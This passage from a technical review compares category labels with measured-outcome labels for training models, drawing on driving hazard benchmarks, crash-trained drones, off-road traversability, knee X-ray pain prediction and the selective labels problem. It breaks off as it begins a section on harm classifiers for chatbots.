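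The researchers scored the model by average precision. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct. Average precision is the average of that share as researchers lower the confidence threshold for a detection and the model finds more of the real objects. A perfect score is 1.

| Objects and data | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects, validation data | 0.795 | 0.829 |
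| Familiar objects, test data, ignoring detections that match no object | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Unseen objects, test data, ignoring detections that match no object | 0.714 | 0.725 |
| Unseen objects, test data, counting those detections as false alarms | 0.652 | 0.345 |

A detection that matches no object belongs to neither the familiar nor the unseen group. The strictest scoring method counts all such detections against the unseen group. This lowers the group's scores, especially for harmless objects, because the model often marked bits of background as harmless objects.

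In the fairest comparison, which uses the same test data and the same way of counting, the score for harmful objects was 0.74 if they were familiar and 0.714 if they were not. The gap is small, but the two groups differ in more than familiarity. Of the 2,025 harmful familiar objects in the test data, only 63 were static and the rest were vehicles and pedestrians, so the comparison is mostly between cars and people and unseen props.

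Some evidence also suggests that the model learned the intended rule. It marked one object as harmful when the car was moving at 6.6 metres per second, and the same object as harmless when the car was closer but moving at only 1.4. Its most common mistake was marking objects as harmful one or two frames (about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds) too early, which is safer than marking them too late.

The experiment didn't include a network trained on category labels. This is a serious gap because the danger-zone formula uses only an object's position and the car's speed and steering angle. If a category detector draws a box around a hay bale and labels it a vehicle, the planning software can still apply the formula to the box and get "harmful". The wrong label doesn't change the result, so the category detector fails only if it draws no box. Taha and colleagues argue that conventional detectors do miss unfamiliar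 objects, but they didn't measure how often this happens on their data. Nobody can tell, then, how much of the 0.714 comes from the harm labels and how much from training a detector to put a box around everything in view.

A model would also lose points for correctly rating a shopping bag in the lane as harmless, because the formula does not account for what an object is.

### Finding objects without naming them

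If the useful part of a danger label is "something is in the way", a detector might learn to recognize this without any harm labels. Class-agnostic detectors are meant to do so by detecting objects of any kind.

Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, started from a standard detector with eight road classes, such as person, car and bicycle, and added a class for unknown objects. They also trained it to predict an occupancy score for each box it draws:

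occupancy = area of the box that labelled objects cover / total area of the box

If a labelled car fills half the box and the rest is road, the target is 0.5. If a car fills half and a bicycle fills the other half, the target is 1. The objects' classes don't affect the target, and the box doesn't have to fit any one object well.

The team then used the same base model to compare this score with the detector's built-in measure of whether a box contains an object, which takes class into account during training. On a benchmark of lost cargo, occupancy raised the share of unknown objects found from 48.62% to 58.56%. The gain on the other four benchmarks was between 0 and 2.5 percentage points. On one of those four, which used scenes from European cities, the detector still found only about 16% of unknown objects.

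This is one of the few comparisons that change the training target while keeping the base model fixed, and its result favours leaving categories out. But the new target records whether an object is present, not how much harm it could do, so an empty bag and a bag of rubble that fill the same space get the same label.

A second filter checks how depth changes inside each box and removes flat things such as road markings and shadows. On the lost-cargo benchmark, this cut the false-alarm rate by about a quarter without reducing the number of unknown objects found.

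*Multimodal Foundational Models for Unsupervised 3D General Obstacle Detection* (Matuszka, Hajas and Szeghy, 2024) describes a way to detect obstacles without training on them. The method gives the word "road" to a pretrained model that finds things from text descriptions, uses a second pretrained model to outline the road surface, and treats gaps in the outline as possible obstacles. A mattress would leave a gap even if neither model had a word for it. The method then uses lidar scans from many moments to help confirm and locate each obstacle.

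The method works only on recordings, because it uses later frames to interpret earlier ones. It finds far fewer obstacles beyond 50 metres, where few laser reflections return, and it raises false alarms beside the road. Matuszka and colleagues used a prompt that asked for the road because they considered words such as "obstacle" and "debris" too vague for a model to match reliably with images.

### Hazards outside the label set

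Simulated hay bales and lost cargo are fairly tidy tests. *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), short for "Challenge Of Out-Of-Label", presents more than 200 dashcam videos of real hazards, many of them rare, such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. More than 10,000 of the marked objects are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. Researchers can use the videos for testing but not for training.

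Entrants in the first competition had to determine when the driver reacted, which marked object was the hazard and what it was called. About three potential hazards were usually in view when a driver reacted. The organisers' baseline chose the object nearest the centre of the image.

The runner-up among 32 teams was *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving*, whose whitelist of ordinary traffic appeared in the first section. These are its scores for identifying the hazard on the competition's hidden test data:

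| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Object nearest the centre | 0.221 |
| Every marked object | 0.355 |
| Every marked object except cars | 0.474 |
| Every marked object outside the whitelist | 0.535 |
| The same, without objects that barely moved | 0.570 |

Position alone did badly, but that baseline is at a disadvantage because it picks only one object. The more informative comparison is between flagging everything, which scored 0.355, and flagging everything outside the whitelist, which scored 0.535. Categories helped here by identifying which objects to ignore.

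The categories didn't have to be right. The whitelist included "tank" and "cloud" because the classifier often gave those labels to vehicles that looked small in the image, especially at night. The team scored 0.162 for naming hazards, far below its score for picking them out. A car could therefore avoid many hazards that its software can't name. However, every COOOL video contains a hazard, so flagging an unusual object is more likely to be right there than on an ordinary drive, where most unusual objects are harmless.

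*Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, on the COOOL videos and a similar amount of ordinary driving. Seven prompts described categories: animals, pedestrians, falling or airborne objects, road debris, low visibility, emergency scenes and construction zones. An eighth described a hazard in general, such as "a driving hazard on the road". For each frame, the system compared the scores for the hazard prompt and a contrasting one, such as "normal driving scene", and raised an alert if the difference passed a threshold.

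They scored the overlap in time between the alerts and the real hazards, p, and between the silences and the hazard-free periods, n. The combined score is

1 − √((1 − p)² + (1 − n)²) / √2

so a system that always raises an alert does badly, as does one that never does.

| When the system raises an alert | Combined score | Hazard overlap (p) | Hazard-free overlap (n) | Hazard videos with an alert | Ordinary clips without one |
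|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any category prompt matches | 0.596 | 0.554 | 0.643 | 96% | 34% |
| Any category prompt or "hazard" matches | 0.571 | 0.605 | 0.539 | 99% | 34% |
| "Hazard" and a category prompt both match | 0.589 | 0.532 | 0.654 | 92% | 70% |

Adding the general prompt caught more hazards but caused more false alarms, and the combined score fell slightly. The "hazard" prompt alone scored 0.572.

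This result favours categories, but only weakly. The researchers sorted the test videos into the seven categories themselves, so the list already covered the hazards in the test. The paper describes no separate data for tuning the thresholds. The result also depends heavily on the wording of the prompts. Changing the construction prompts from "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" to "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" cut that category's score from 0.564 to 0.305, a drop about ten times as large as the gap between the first two systems. Greer and colleagues also tested only what CLIP had already learned from images and captions, without training it on either kind of label.

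The third system is the most useful in practice. Requiring both prompts to match raised the share of ordinary clips with no false alarm from 34% to 70%. But a hazard that matches none of the seven categories can never trigger an alert. Even when a category covered the hazard, the match could be poor. For example, "road debris", the category closest to a fallen mattress, had a hazard overlap of only 0.230.

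### What models learn from examples of driving

Many recent driving models plan a path directly from camera images. They learn mostly by imitating recorded drives, so their main training target is the path the driver took rather than a category or a consequence. Such models might learn a general concept of danger, because good drivers avoid dangerous objects.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location and surrounding traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other changes one thing, such as the type of obstacle. Seven trained models completed an average of 22.8% fewer routes successfully on the changed routes. The researchers then examined the four best models more closely, using a score out of 100 that combines driving quality with success rate.

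The four models failed almost completely when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, even though the obstacles were large and in plain view. Three scored about 11 or 12, and the fourth scored 23. Poor vision can't explain all of this, because PlanT 2.0, which scored about 12, gets the exact position of every object from the simulator.

Changes to roadworks showed that some of the models had learned shortcuts instead. PlanT 2.0 had learned to change lanes in response to traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't blocking its way, apparently because the mailbox resembled a cone in size and position.

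Scores fell much less, by an average of 7.2%, in scenes where the car only had to brake or stop for something unfamiliar. Some of these scenes had animals in place of pedestrians, and two of the models were more likely to respond correctly to animals with visible, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs or crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. So even in these scenes, the response depended partly on how closely the new object resembled a familiar one.

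Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that CARLA's standard scenarios reuse a small set of objects. This creates the kind of tie described in the previous section. If every obstacle in training comes with cones, the rule "go round cones" fits the recorded paths as well as "go round obstacles".

### Teaching a model to brake

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited real images from driving datasets, inserting a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the vehicle would hit it within half a second to two seconds. Each edited scene was otherwise identical to its original, so any change in the planned path came from the inserted object. The objects weren't hard to spot, since an ordinary detector found them in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images.

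The researchers tested six driving models, four built on models that link images with text and two built on models that generate video. The main score was the percentage of scenes in which the planned path avoided an at-fault collision and, where map data allowed a check, stayed on the drivable road. They measured how much this score rose when the object was visible to the model.

It barely rose for four of the models. With one exception, their gains for pedestrians were below one percentage point, and their largest gain for a stationary car was 5.6 points. The other two models, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, gained up to about 36 points when they had more time to react. Even in the best case, 62% of the planned paths were unsafe.

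The Alpamayo models also write out their reasoning before planning a path. When a pedestrian was in the way, the text usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but the planned path mostly did not brake the car hard enough. Stating the right category and the right judgement of danger was not enough to prevent a collision, which is a problem for any proposal that changes only what a model recognises.

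The researchers then took one of the four weak models, ReCogDrive, and trained it further on braking. For each obstacle they computed a target path that keeps to the original route but stops one metre short. If the car starts at speed v and has a distance d in which to stop, the target deceleration is

a = v² / (2d), up to a maximum of 8 metres per second squared

A car moving at 10 metres per second with an obstacle 11 metres ahead has 10 metres to stop, so it should brake at 5 metres per second squared. If maximum braking wouldn't prevent the collision, the target path still slows the car as much as possible.

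Training on these scenes alone could have taught the model to brake whenever it saw an inserted object. So the researchers used 11,742 scenes with an obstacle in the path, the same number with those objects placed off the path, and the same number of unedited scenes. For the last two groups, the target was the path the driver had taken. The researchers thus trained the model to brake for a pedestrian in the path but carry on when the same pedestrian was elsewhere, as in the example of the barrel in the lane and the barrel on the verge.

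Seeing the obstacle raised ReCogDrive's safety score by 0.5 points before this training and by 41.4 points afterwards. The model's score for ordinary driving hardly changed, from 86.2 to 86.0.

The extra training included no animals, so a separate test used them as the unfamiliar objects. Before that training, seeing an animal in the path raised the safety score by 0.1 points. Afterwards, it raised the score by 28.1 points. About two-thirds of the benefit carried over to a new kind of object, although the animal test was much smaller, with 291 scenes compared with 3,228.

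A third test showed that the model was not merely reacting to traces of image editing. The researchers took 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed and motion data given to the model, so that a collision was imminent. The share of safe paths rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

This is the best evidence so far that a target based on a situation rather than an object's name can carry over to objects absent from training on that target. The braking path specifies what to do rather than what would happen otherwise, so it is not strictly a consequence label. But it comes from the same kind of calculation, since the car needs to brake only if it would hit something.

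The result doesn't show that such targets work better than category labels, because Theodoridis and colleagues didn't train a matching model on categories. They also changed only the part of ReCogDrive that plans the path, not the part that interprets images. They suggest that the image part already represented whether the road ahead was blocked. If so, the extra training taught the model to act on information it already had, not to recognise danger in new objects. The image part's earlier training may well have included many category names, in which case the result also fits the previous section's approach of training on detailed categories first and consequences second.

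*ReactBench-AD* shares another limit with the danger-zone experiment. Every object in the car's path called for braking, and none was harmless, like an empty bag. A model could therefore fit all the training scenes by learning to brake for anything in the way. That rule also gives the right answer for animals, but it would make the car stop just as hard for a sheet of newspaper.

Both experiments test whether a model can tell that an unfamiliar object is in the way, but not whether it can tell if hitting that object would do any damage. To test that, the training data would need pairs such as the empty and full bags in the previous section, and the test would need unseen objects that differ in harm in the same way. A second network would also need to be trained on the same images with category labels, for comparison. Measured labels for such data are hard to get on public roads, whereas small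 robots can learn from their own collisions.

Schmarje and colleagues warn that false alarms can be as dangerous as missed objects, for example when an emergency braking system brakes unnecessarily. Worry about false alarms was the reason for the one-second delay in Tempe.

### Why vehicles still need categories

Categories help predict movement. A deer and a mailbox at the side of the road are equally far outside the danger zone, but only the deer might run into the lane. Uber's software used categories for this purpose. A system without them would have to learn from appearance and past motion alone which objects are likely to move.

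But the prediction can be wrong when an object doesn't behave like a typical member of its class. When a stationary car appeared in the lane, one Alpamayo model's reasoning described it as stationary in only a third of cases, and the other's in only a quarter. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to expect vehicles ahead to be moving. In a similar example from *Fail2Drive*, an emergency vehicle takes the right of way from the car under test. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car that did the same thing, two models crashed more often, possibly because they had learned to associate breaking priority rules only with emergency vehicles.

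Traffic law is the other reason to keep categories. A driver's duties depend on what kind of road user or sign is present, so Mori and colleagues could derive their classes from German traffic law. Arizona's statutes also have rules for pedestrians, and the NTSB found that the woman in Tempe broke them by crossing outside a crosswalk.

A label such as "would damage the vehicle if it drove on" marks a stop sign as harmless because the sign stands beside the road, yet the car must stop. One could define a consequence that includes breaking the law or hitting crossing traffic, but a model would still have to recognise the sign to predict it. In *Fail2Drive*, snow, stickers and other changes to the signs did not affect three of the four models closely studied. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, and its rate of stop violations rose from 6% to 33%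 of scenes.

A car can use categories and still respond to objects it can't name. Schmarje and colleagues kept the eight road classes and added a way to detect everything else, and Matuszka and colleagues combined a list of familiar classes with a search for general obstacles. Such a system can use an object's category to inform its prediction when the category is reliable, and use the object's observed motion when it isn't. Uber's software also had a class for unknown objects, but it treated them as stationary.

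## What is gained and lost by using measured outcomes as labels?

A small robot can collect measured labels by driving around and bumping into things. Its sensors record each collision, jolt or wheel slip, and a program then labels the camera images taken just before it with the outcome. Roboticists call this self-supervised learning because the labels come from the robot's own sensors.

### Learning from crashes

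In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) sent a cheap drone with a protective hull through 20 indoor environments. It flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and set off in another direction. In about 40 hours of flying, it crashed 11,500 times.

The drone's accelerometer recorded the moment of each impact. The researchers labelled images from the start of each flight as safe for flying straight ahead and images from the end as unsafe, and left out the middle. A network learned to tell the two apart. To steer the drone, the network rated the left side, the right side and the whole of the camera image, and the drone turned towards the side rated safer.

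The table gives the average distance flown before a collision, over five flights per site. The researchers compared their network with one that steered by estimating distances from the camera image, and with human pilots who saw only what the camera saw.

| Test site | In the training data? | Distance-estimating network | Crash-trained network | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | no | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
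| Hallway | no | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Hallway with chairs | no | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |
| Hall with right-angle turns | no | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |
| Office floor | yes | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Building entrance | yes | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |

In the four new places, the drone flew about two to nine times as far with the crash-trained network as with its rival. The biggest advantage was at the glass doors. Glass makes the nearest obstacle look further away than it is, but the crash-trained network's training data included collisions with glass elsewhere, and Gandhi and colleagues think the network may have learned to recognise glass.

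These buildings were new, but the kinds of object in them may not have been. The rival network had learned distances, not categories, so the experiment doesn't compare consequence labels with category labels. The crash-trained network had also first learned to name objects in ImageNet photographs, so it followed the order suggested earlier, with categories first and consequences second.

Three years later, *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) applied the idea to a 17-kilogram wheeled robot, which gathered 42 hours of data. Off road, a sudden change in the robot's motion-sensor readings counted as a collision, and ground counted as bumpy if the robot rocked faster than a set threshold. In town, even a robot this small could damage property, so the researchers replaced the measured collision label with a computed proxy, a lidar reading of a nearby obstacle. They couldn't use this proxy off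 road because it treated grass as an obstacle.

The network takes a camera image and a series of planned speeds and turns, and predicts the collisions, bumps and positions that would follow. Because the action is part of the input, the label doesn't depend on a fixed assumption about what the vehicle does. The network can predict a high risk of hitting a barrel if the vehicle drives straight on and a low risk of hitting the same barrel if it turns left.

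In town, Kahn and colleagues' robot and a lidar-steered system each reached the goal in all 25 trials, but Kahn's robot had a smoother ride, with an average bumpiness of 8.7 compared with 13.3. It had learned to prefer concrete paths without anyone labelling a path. Off road, the lidar system sometimes failed to move because it treated the surrounding grass as a wall. Kahn's robot had driven through some tall grass and got stuck in other patches, so its data included both outcomes within one category, which are the tie-breaking cases recommended in the second section.

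Measured labels didn't guarantee success in new places. In one test, a model trained in one area crashed on every trial in another. After training on three more hours of data from the new area, it succeeded every time. A model trained only on those three hours mostly failed, so the earlier data helped. The model trained on all 42 hours did drive through three environments that were not in its data, including a forest. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the method can generalise if the training data are large and varied enough.

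### Recorded outcomes against terrain labels

Off-road robots need to know how hard a patch of ground is to cross, which researchers call its traversability. One way to estimate it is to classify the terrain and look up a cost for each class, much like the damage table h(c) in the second section. One of the cost maps in *Seeing Through the Feet* (2026) works this way, using a fixed list of terrain types with hand-assigned costs. According to *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), this approach requires a lot of manual labelling and is limited by its fixed set of classes.

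The alternative is to record what happens to the vehicle. *DGT-Map* (2026) mentions two common signals, vertical acceleration and the gap between a vehicle's commanded and actual motion. Because a vehicle always crosses ground in some direction, such labels can also distinguish driving up a slope from driving down it, which the label "grass" cannot.

Researchers disagree about which approach works better in unfamiliar environments. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) says that methods based on terrain classes often fail in unseen environments. *Sem-NaVAE* (2026) says nearly the same about methods trained on a robot's experience, and attributes the problem to their lack of high-level scene understanding. Both statements come from reviews of earlier work, not from experiments comparing the two kinds of label.

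In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) came closer to such an experiment. They trained four small networks on top of the same pretrained vision model. One learned from 2,952 images in which people had marked the ground, with the labels reduced to "traversable" and "not traversable". The other three learned from about 104,000 frames that an all-terrain vehicle had recorded, with labels based on where it drove. They then tested all four networks on a wheeled robot, on the same route and the same day, driving about 1.1 kilometres with each.

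| Source of "traversable" labels | AUC on images that people labelled | Share of the drive under autonomous control | Times a person took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's markings | 0.985 | 96.3% | 7 |
| The whole surface the vehicle drove on | 0.956 | 99.0% | 3 |
| Similar-looking patches of the image | 0.948 | 97.7% | 3 |
| The wheel track alone | 0.639 | 87.5% | 8 |

The network trained on people's markings scored highest on the image test, but two of the networks trained on driving did better on the robot on this route. The image test favours human labels because people also labelled its answers, following the same convention, so it is a poor guide to which label is more useful.

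The field result is encouraging but not decisive. The difference between three interventions and seven is small on a single route, and the count includes cases where the network was right but the route planner couldn't handle a sharp turn. The networks also trained on different images, and those trained on driving had about 35 times as many. The label "traversable" is closer to a person's judgement of a consequence than to a category such as "mud", so the experiment mainly compares people's judgement with a record of where a vehicle went.

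Even the best-performing network relied on categories. A pretrained model divided each image into regions using 11 terms, including "tall grass", "mud" and "puddle", to find "the whole surface". If the vehicle's path covered at least 5% of a region, the entire region was labelled traversable, so the categories determined how far each outcome-based label extended. Without this step or the similar one based on appearance, labels from the driving data did worse than people's markings.

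Spreading labels in this way can introduce errors, because a robot tests only the ground it touches. *TACOS* (2026) warns that similar-looking ground may not support the robot equally well. For example, one firm foothold at the edge of a bog could lead to the whole bog being labelled safe.

Driving data also lack negative examples. Bonilla and colleagues point out that a patch of grass may be traversable even if the vehicle did not cross it, so in their best version only the sky counted as definitely untraversable. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), a learned cost map was too cautious where grass turned to brush and at the edges of drainage channels. The paper links this to a shortage of "traversable but unusual" terrain in the examples.

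Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, deal with new terrain by letting the robot keep learning. Their system first records five minutes of driving on an easy surface, in their case asphalt. It then scores other ground by how closely the readings from the robot's motion sensors and joints resemble those from the asphalt:

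score = (P · A) / (|P| |A|)

Here P is a list of numbers that summarises the readings from the new ground, and A is the average list for asphalt. Identical readings score 1. A vision network learns to predict these scores from images, and the system updates itself as the robot encounters new surfaces. The researchers collected about 50,000 images on 11 terrains with a four-legged robot and a wheeled one, and found that the scores correlated with the energy needed to cross each terrain.

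No person has to decide how bad gravel is, but the score is still a proxy. It measures how much a surface feels like asphalt, and a surface could feel different without being any harder to cross. The robot also has to cross new ground before it can learn from it, so it can't safely learn about hazards such as cliff edges this way.

### X-rays that predict pain

In medicine, an expert's grade of a condition can differ widely from the patient's experience of it. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues argue in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024) that a model trained to reproduce clinicians' decisions is built on the assumption that those decisions are correct, so it can perform no better than the clinicians. Grote and Keeling's main case in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) is a study of knee X-rays that tested the effect of using patients' pain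 as the training target instead.

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays show equally severe arthritis. Stress or other causes outside the knee might explain this, or the usual grading system might miss damage inside the knee. That system, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, rates X-rays from 0 to 4. Researchers developed it decades ago in white British populations.

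The data covered 4,172 patients with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it, and included 36,369 observations, one for each knee at each visit. Patients rated their pain on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. The researchers trained a network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on the remaining 1,295 patients.

They then fitted an equation of the form

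pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × severity

once with the radiologists' grade as the severity and once with the network's prediction. The number b is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose knees are equally severe. Without any measure of severity, the gap was 10.6 points. The radiologists' grade reduced it to 9.7, and the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
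|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. The 95% confidence intervals are fairly wide, at 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, but they are far apart.

The network could give any score, whereas radiologists had only five grades, which might have given it an unfair advantage. To check this, the researchers sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the grades. The grouped predictions still explained 4.5 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grades did, and they matched those grades for only 49% of knees, so the network was ranking the knees differently as well as more finely.

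This comparison is between a network and radiologists, not between two networks trained on different targets. But to check their method, the researchers also trained the same type of network to predict the grade, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the grades. A network that predicts the grade this closely would probably explain about as little of the pain gap as the grade itself, which suggests that most of the difference came from the choice of target.

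The pain network did not train on pain alone. It also had to predict 19 features that radiologists score, including the grade and signs such as bony growths and narrowed joints. For each X-ray, its loss was

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)², over the 19 features

where Y is the patient's pain score, Cⱼ is the radiologists' score for feature j, the hats mark the network's predictions, and λ sets how much the features count. The researchers added the features to guide the network towards medically meaningful patterns. The study therefore supports adding a measured outcome to experts' labels, and gives no reason to throw the experts' labels away.

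The researchers ran two further tests of how well the result generalizes. In the first, they repeatedly trained the network on data from four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap at the excluded site, compared with 7% for the grade. In the second, they removed every Black patient from the training set. The resulting network explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, whereas networks trained on diverse sets of the same size averaged 4.9 times. Excluding the group from training roughly halved the outcome label's advantage but didn't eliminate it.

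Balagopalan and colleagues go too far in writing that the model "eliminated" racial disparities in the assessment of X-rays, since 57% of the pain gap remained. The model's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Grote and Keeling object that the study offers no causal explanation for its claim that the causes lie inside the knee. They also discuss whether the model works better for Black patients than for white patients, though they call this worry speculative.

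The choice of label could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. In a simulation, the researchers counted a knee as eligible for surgery if it had severe pain and severe arthritis. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's prediction raised the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%, though nobody has shown that the extra operations would have helped.

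### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Measured labels can also make racial gaps worse. Both Balagopalan and colleagues and Grote and Keeling cite a program for allocating health care that used costs as a proxy for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. Hospitals used the program's scores to choose patients for extra care, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

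Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs €10,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and costs €6,000. Both figures are accurate, but a model that predicts them perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need of help. The target is misspecified, in the sense used in the second section, and more data won't correct this because every new record repeats the same error.

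Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same data with different targets. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large when the target was the number of active chronic conditions as when it was total cost. All of these targets were measurements, so a developer who chooses measured labels over category labels still has to decide what to measure.

Costs are a bad proxy for need partly because they depend on what the health system did as well as how ill the patient was. Pain scores share this weakness to a lesser degree. A patient on strong painkillers may report less pain than an untreated patient with the same knee damage, so the label partly reflects the treatment.

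### Barrels that never do any damage

A driver's response can almost completely hide how dangerous an object is. Suppose a company records 1,000 encounters with steel barrels in the lane and 1,000 with plastic bags. Drivers brake or swerve for nearly all the barrels and drive over most of the bags, a few of which turn out to hold rubble.

| | Barrels | Bags |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
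| Driver hits the object | 10 | 900 |
| Vehicle damaged | 9 | 27 |
| Damage per encounter | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Damage per collision | 90% | 3% |

A network that learns to predict damage from these records will rate bags as three times as dangerous as barrels. Every label is accurate. The trouble is that the chance of damage in an encounter is the product of two probabilities:

P(damage) = P(hit) × P(damage if hit)

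Drivers rarely hit barrels because they know that hitting one is likely to damage the car. A network trained on the outcomes of their driving would therefore predict a low risk of damage from barrels. If a self-driving car used that network to decide what to brake for, it would drive into barrels, and nine in ten would damage it.

Keeping only the encounters that ended in a collision gives damage rates of 90% for barrels and 3% for bags, but it leaves just ten barrels, which may not be typical. If half of the 1,000 barrels were light plastic ones, and drivers could tell which and hit only those, the records would contain ten collisions and no damage, even though hitting a randomly chosen barrel would do damage half the time.

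Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, in a paper of the same name. Their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, and judges base their decisions partly on things that aren't in the file, such as the defendant's behaviour in court. Released defendants may therefore be more likely to return than jailed defendants with identical files. A model trained on released defendants would then underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

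The same problem affects terrain labels. In *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025), Samson, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues measured how much two robots slipped on asphalt, grass, gravel, ice, mud and sand. They point out that slip depends on the driving as well as the ground, since a vehicle that drifts round a corner slips more than one that turns slowly. A cautious driver's records could therefore make ice look safer than it is. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) describes recent methods that include the vehicle's motion when estimating terrain difficulty.

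### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct remedy is to choose actions without regard to the danger. Human pilots avoid obstacles when they can, so recordings of their flights contain no crashes to learn from. Gandhi and colleagues therefore chose the drone's directions at random. They also decided against crashing it by hand, because people's intuitions would have influenced what it hit.

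Random action still takes some design. Kahn and colleagues found that choosing a new random command each moment would make their robot drive mostly straight ahead, so they linked each command to the previous ones to produce longer turns. Samson and colleagues first worked out which speeds and accelerations their robots could take without damage, then sent them automatic commands that covered the full range of possible speeds and turns. Typical human driving covers only a small part of that range.

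Learning from measured outcomes works when mistakes do little harm. Gandhi and colleagues could easily replace their drone's hull, and when Kahn and colleagues' robot flipped over, someone turned it upright. Kahn and colleagues state that their robot can learn only about events that it has experienced and that its sensors can measure, and that those events, including collisions, must be acceptable. A company therefore can't randomise whether its cars brake for pedestrians. Kahn and colleagues also tested their robot only in places without moving people or cars.

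A simulator can run collisions that nobody would allow on a road. The braking targets in *ReactBench-AD* came from a simpler calculation of the same sort, and language-model researchers have also tried simulated outcomes. Gandhi and colleagues doubted that simulation would be enough for their drone. They thought that models trained in simulators transfer well to simple places such as empty corridors, but that simulated images differ more from real ones in cluttered rooms.

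A simulator can calculate the damage from a car hitting a bag only if its designers have specified the bag's weight and stiffness. If they give every bag the same weight, every bag will get the same simulated label, and the outcome label becomes, in effect, a category label. They could vary the weights at random, but they would then need to know how often real bags are heavy and what heavy bags look like.

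The third remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from the existing records. One standard statistical method gives more weight to the rare cases in which the driver did not respond. Let Hᵢ be 1 if the driver hit object i and 0 otherwise, let Dᵢ be 1 if the vehicle was damaged, and let p(xᵢ) be the probability that a driver hits an object that looks like this one. The estimated rate of damage if every driver drove on is

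(1/n) Σ Hᵢ Dᵢ / p(xᵢ)

For the barrels in the table, p is 10 in 1,000, or 0.01, so each damaging collision counts as 100. Nine of these add up to 900, and dividing by 1,000 encounters gives the correct 90%. But one more damaging collision would raise the estimate by ten percentage points, so labels are unreliable when collisions are rare.

The method also requires the photograph to show everything that influenced the drivers. If they could tell plastic barrels from steel ones and the camera couldn't, the ten harmless collisions would still give an estimate of zero. A better camera would distinguish the barrels, but p would then be zero for steel ones, and weighting can't correct for the missing collisions.

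Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around the hidden information by using differences in how lenient judges are. They start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. They let a model choose which of these to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compare its failure rate with that judge's. This is a fair test if the judges receive similar mixes of cases. The method evaluates a model but doesn't supply labels for the defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed.

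The equivalent on the road would be to learn from careless drivers, who hit some things that others avoid. If even they avoid steel barrels, the label for a steel barrel has to come from a simulation, a deliberate crash test or somebody's judgement.

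## Do harm classifiers do better when they predict effects?

Companies that run chatbots and comment sections use classifiers to catch harmful text, and most of these work from a harm taxonomy. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) presents typical classifiers, which use seven categories: physical harm, hate and defamation, sexual content, self-harm, sensitive information, harmful advice and illicit acts. The classifier gives each message a separate score between 0 and 1 for each category. If any score passes a threshold, normally 0.5, it outputs "unsafe" and the matching categories. Otherwise it outputs "safe", which only means that the message matched none of the seven categories.

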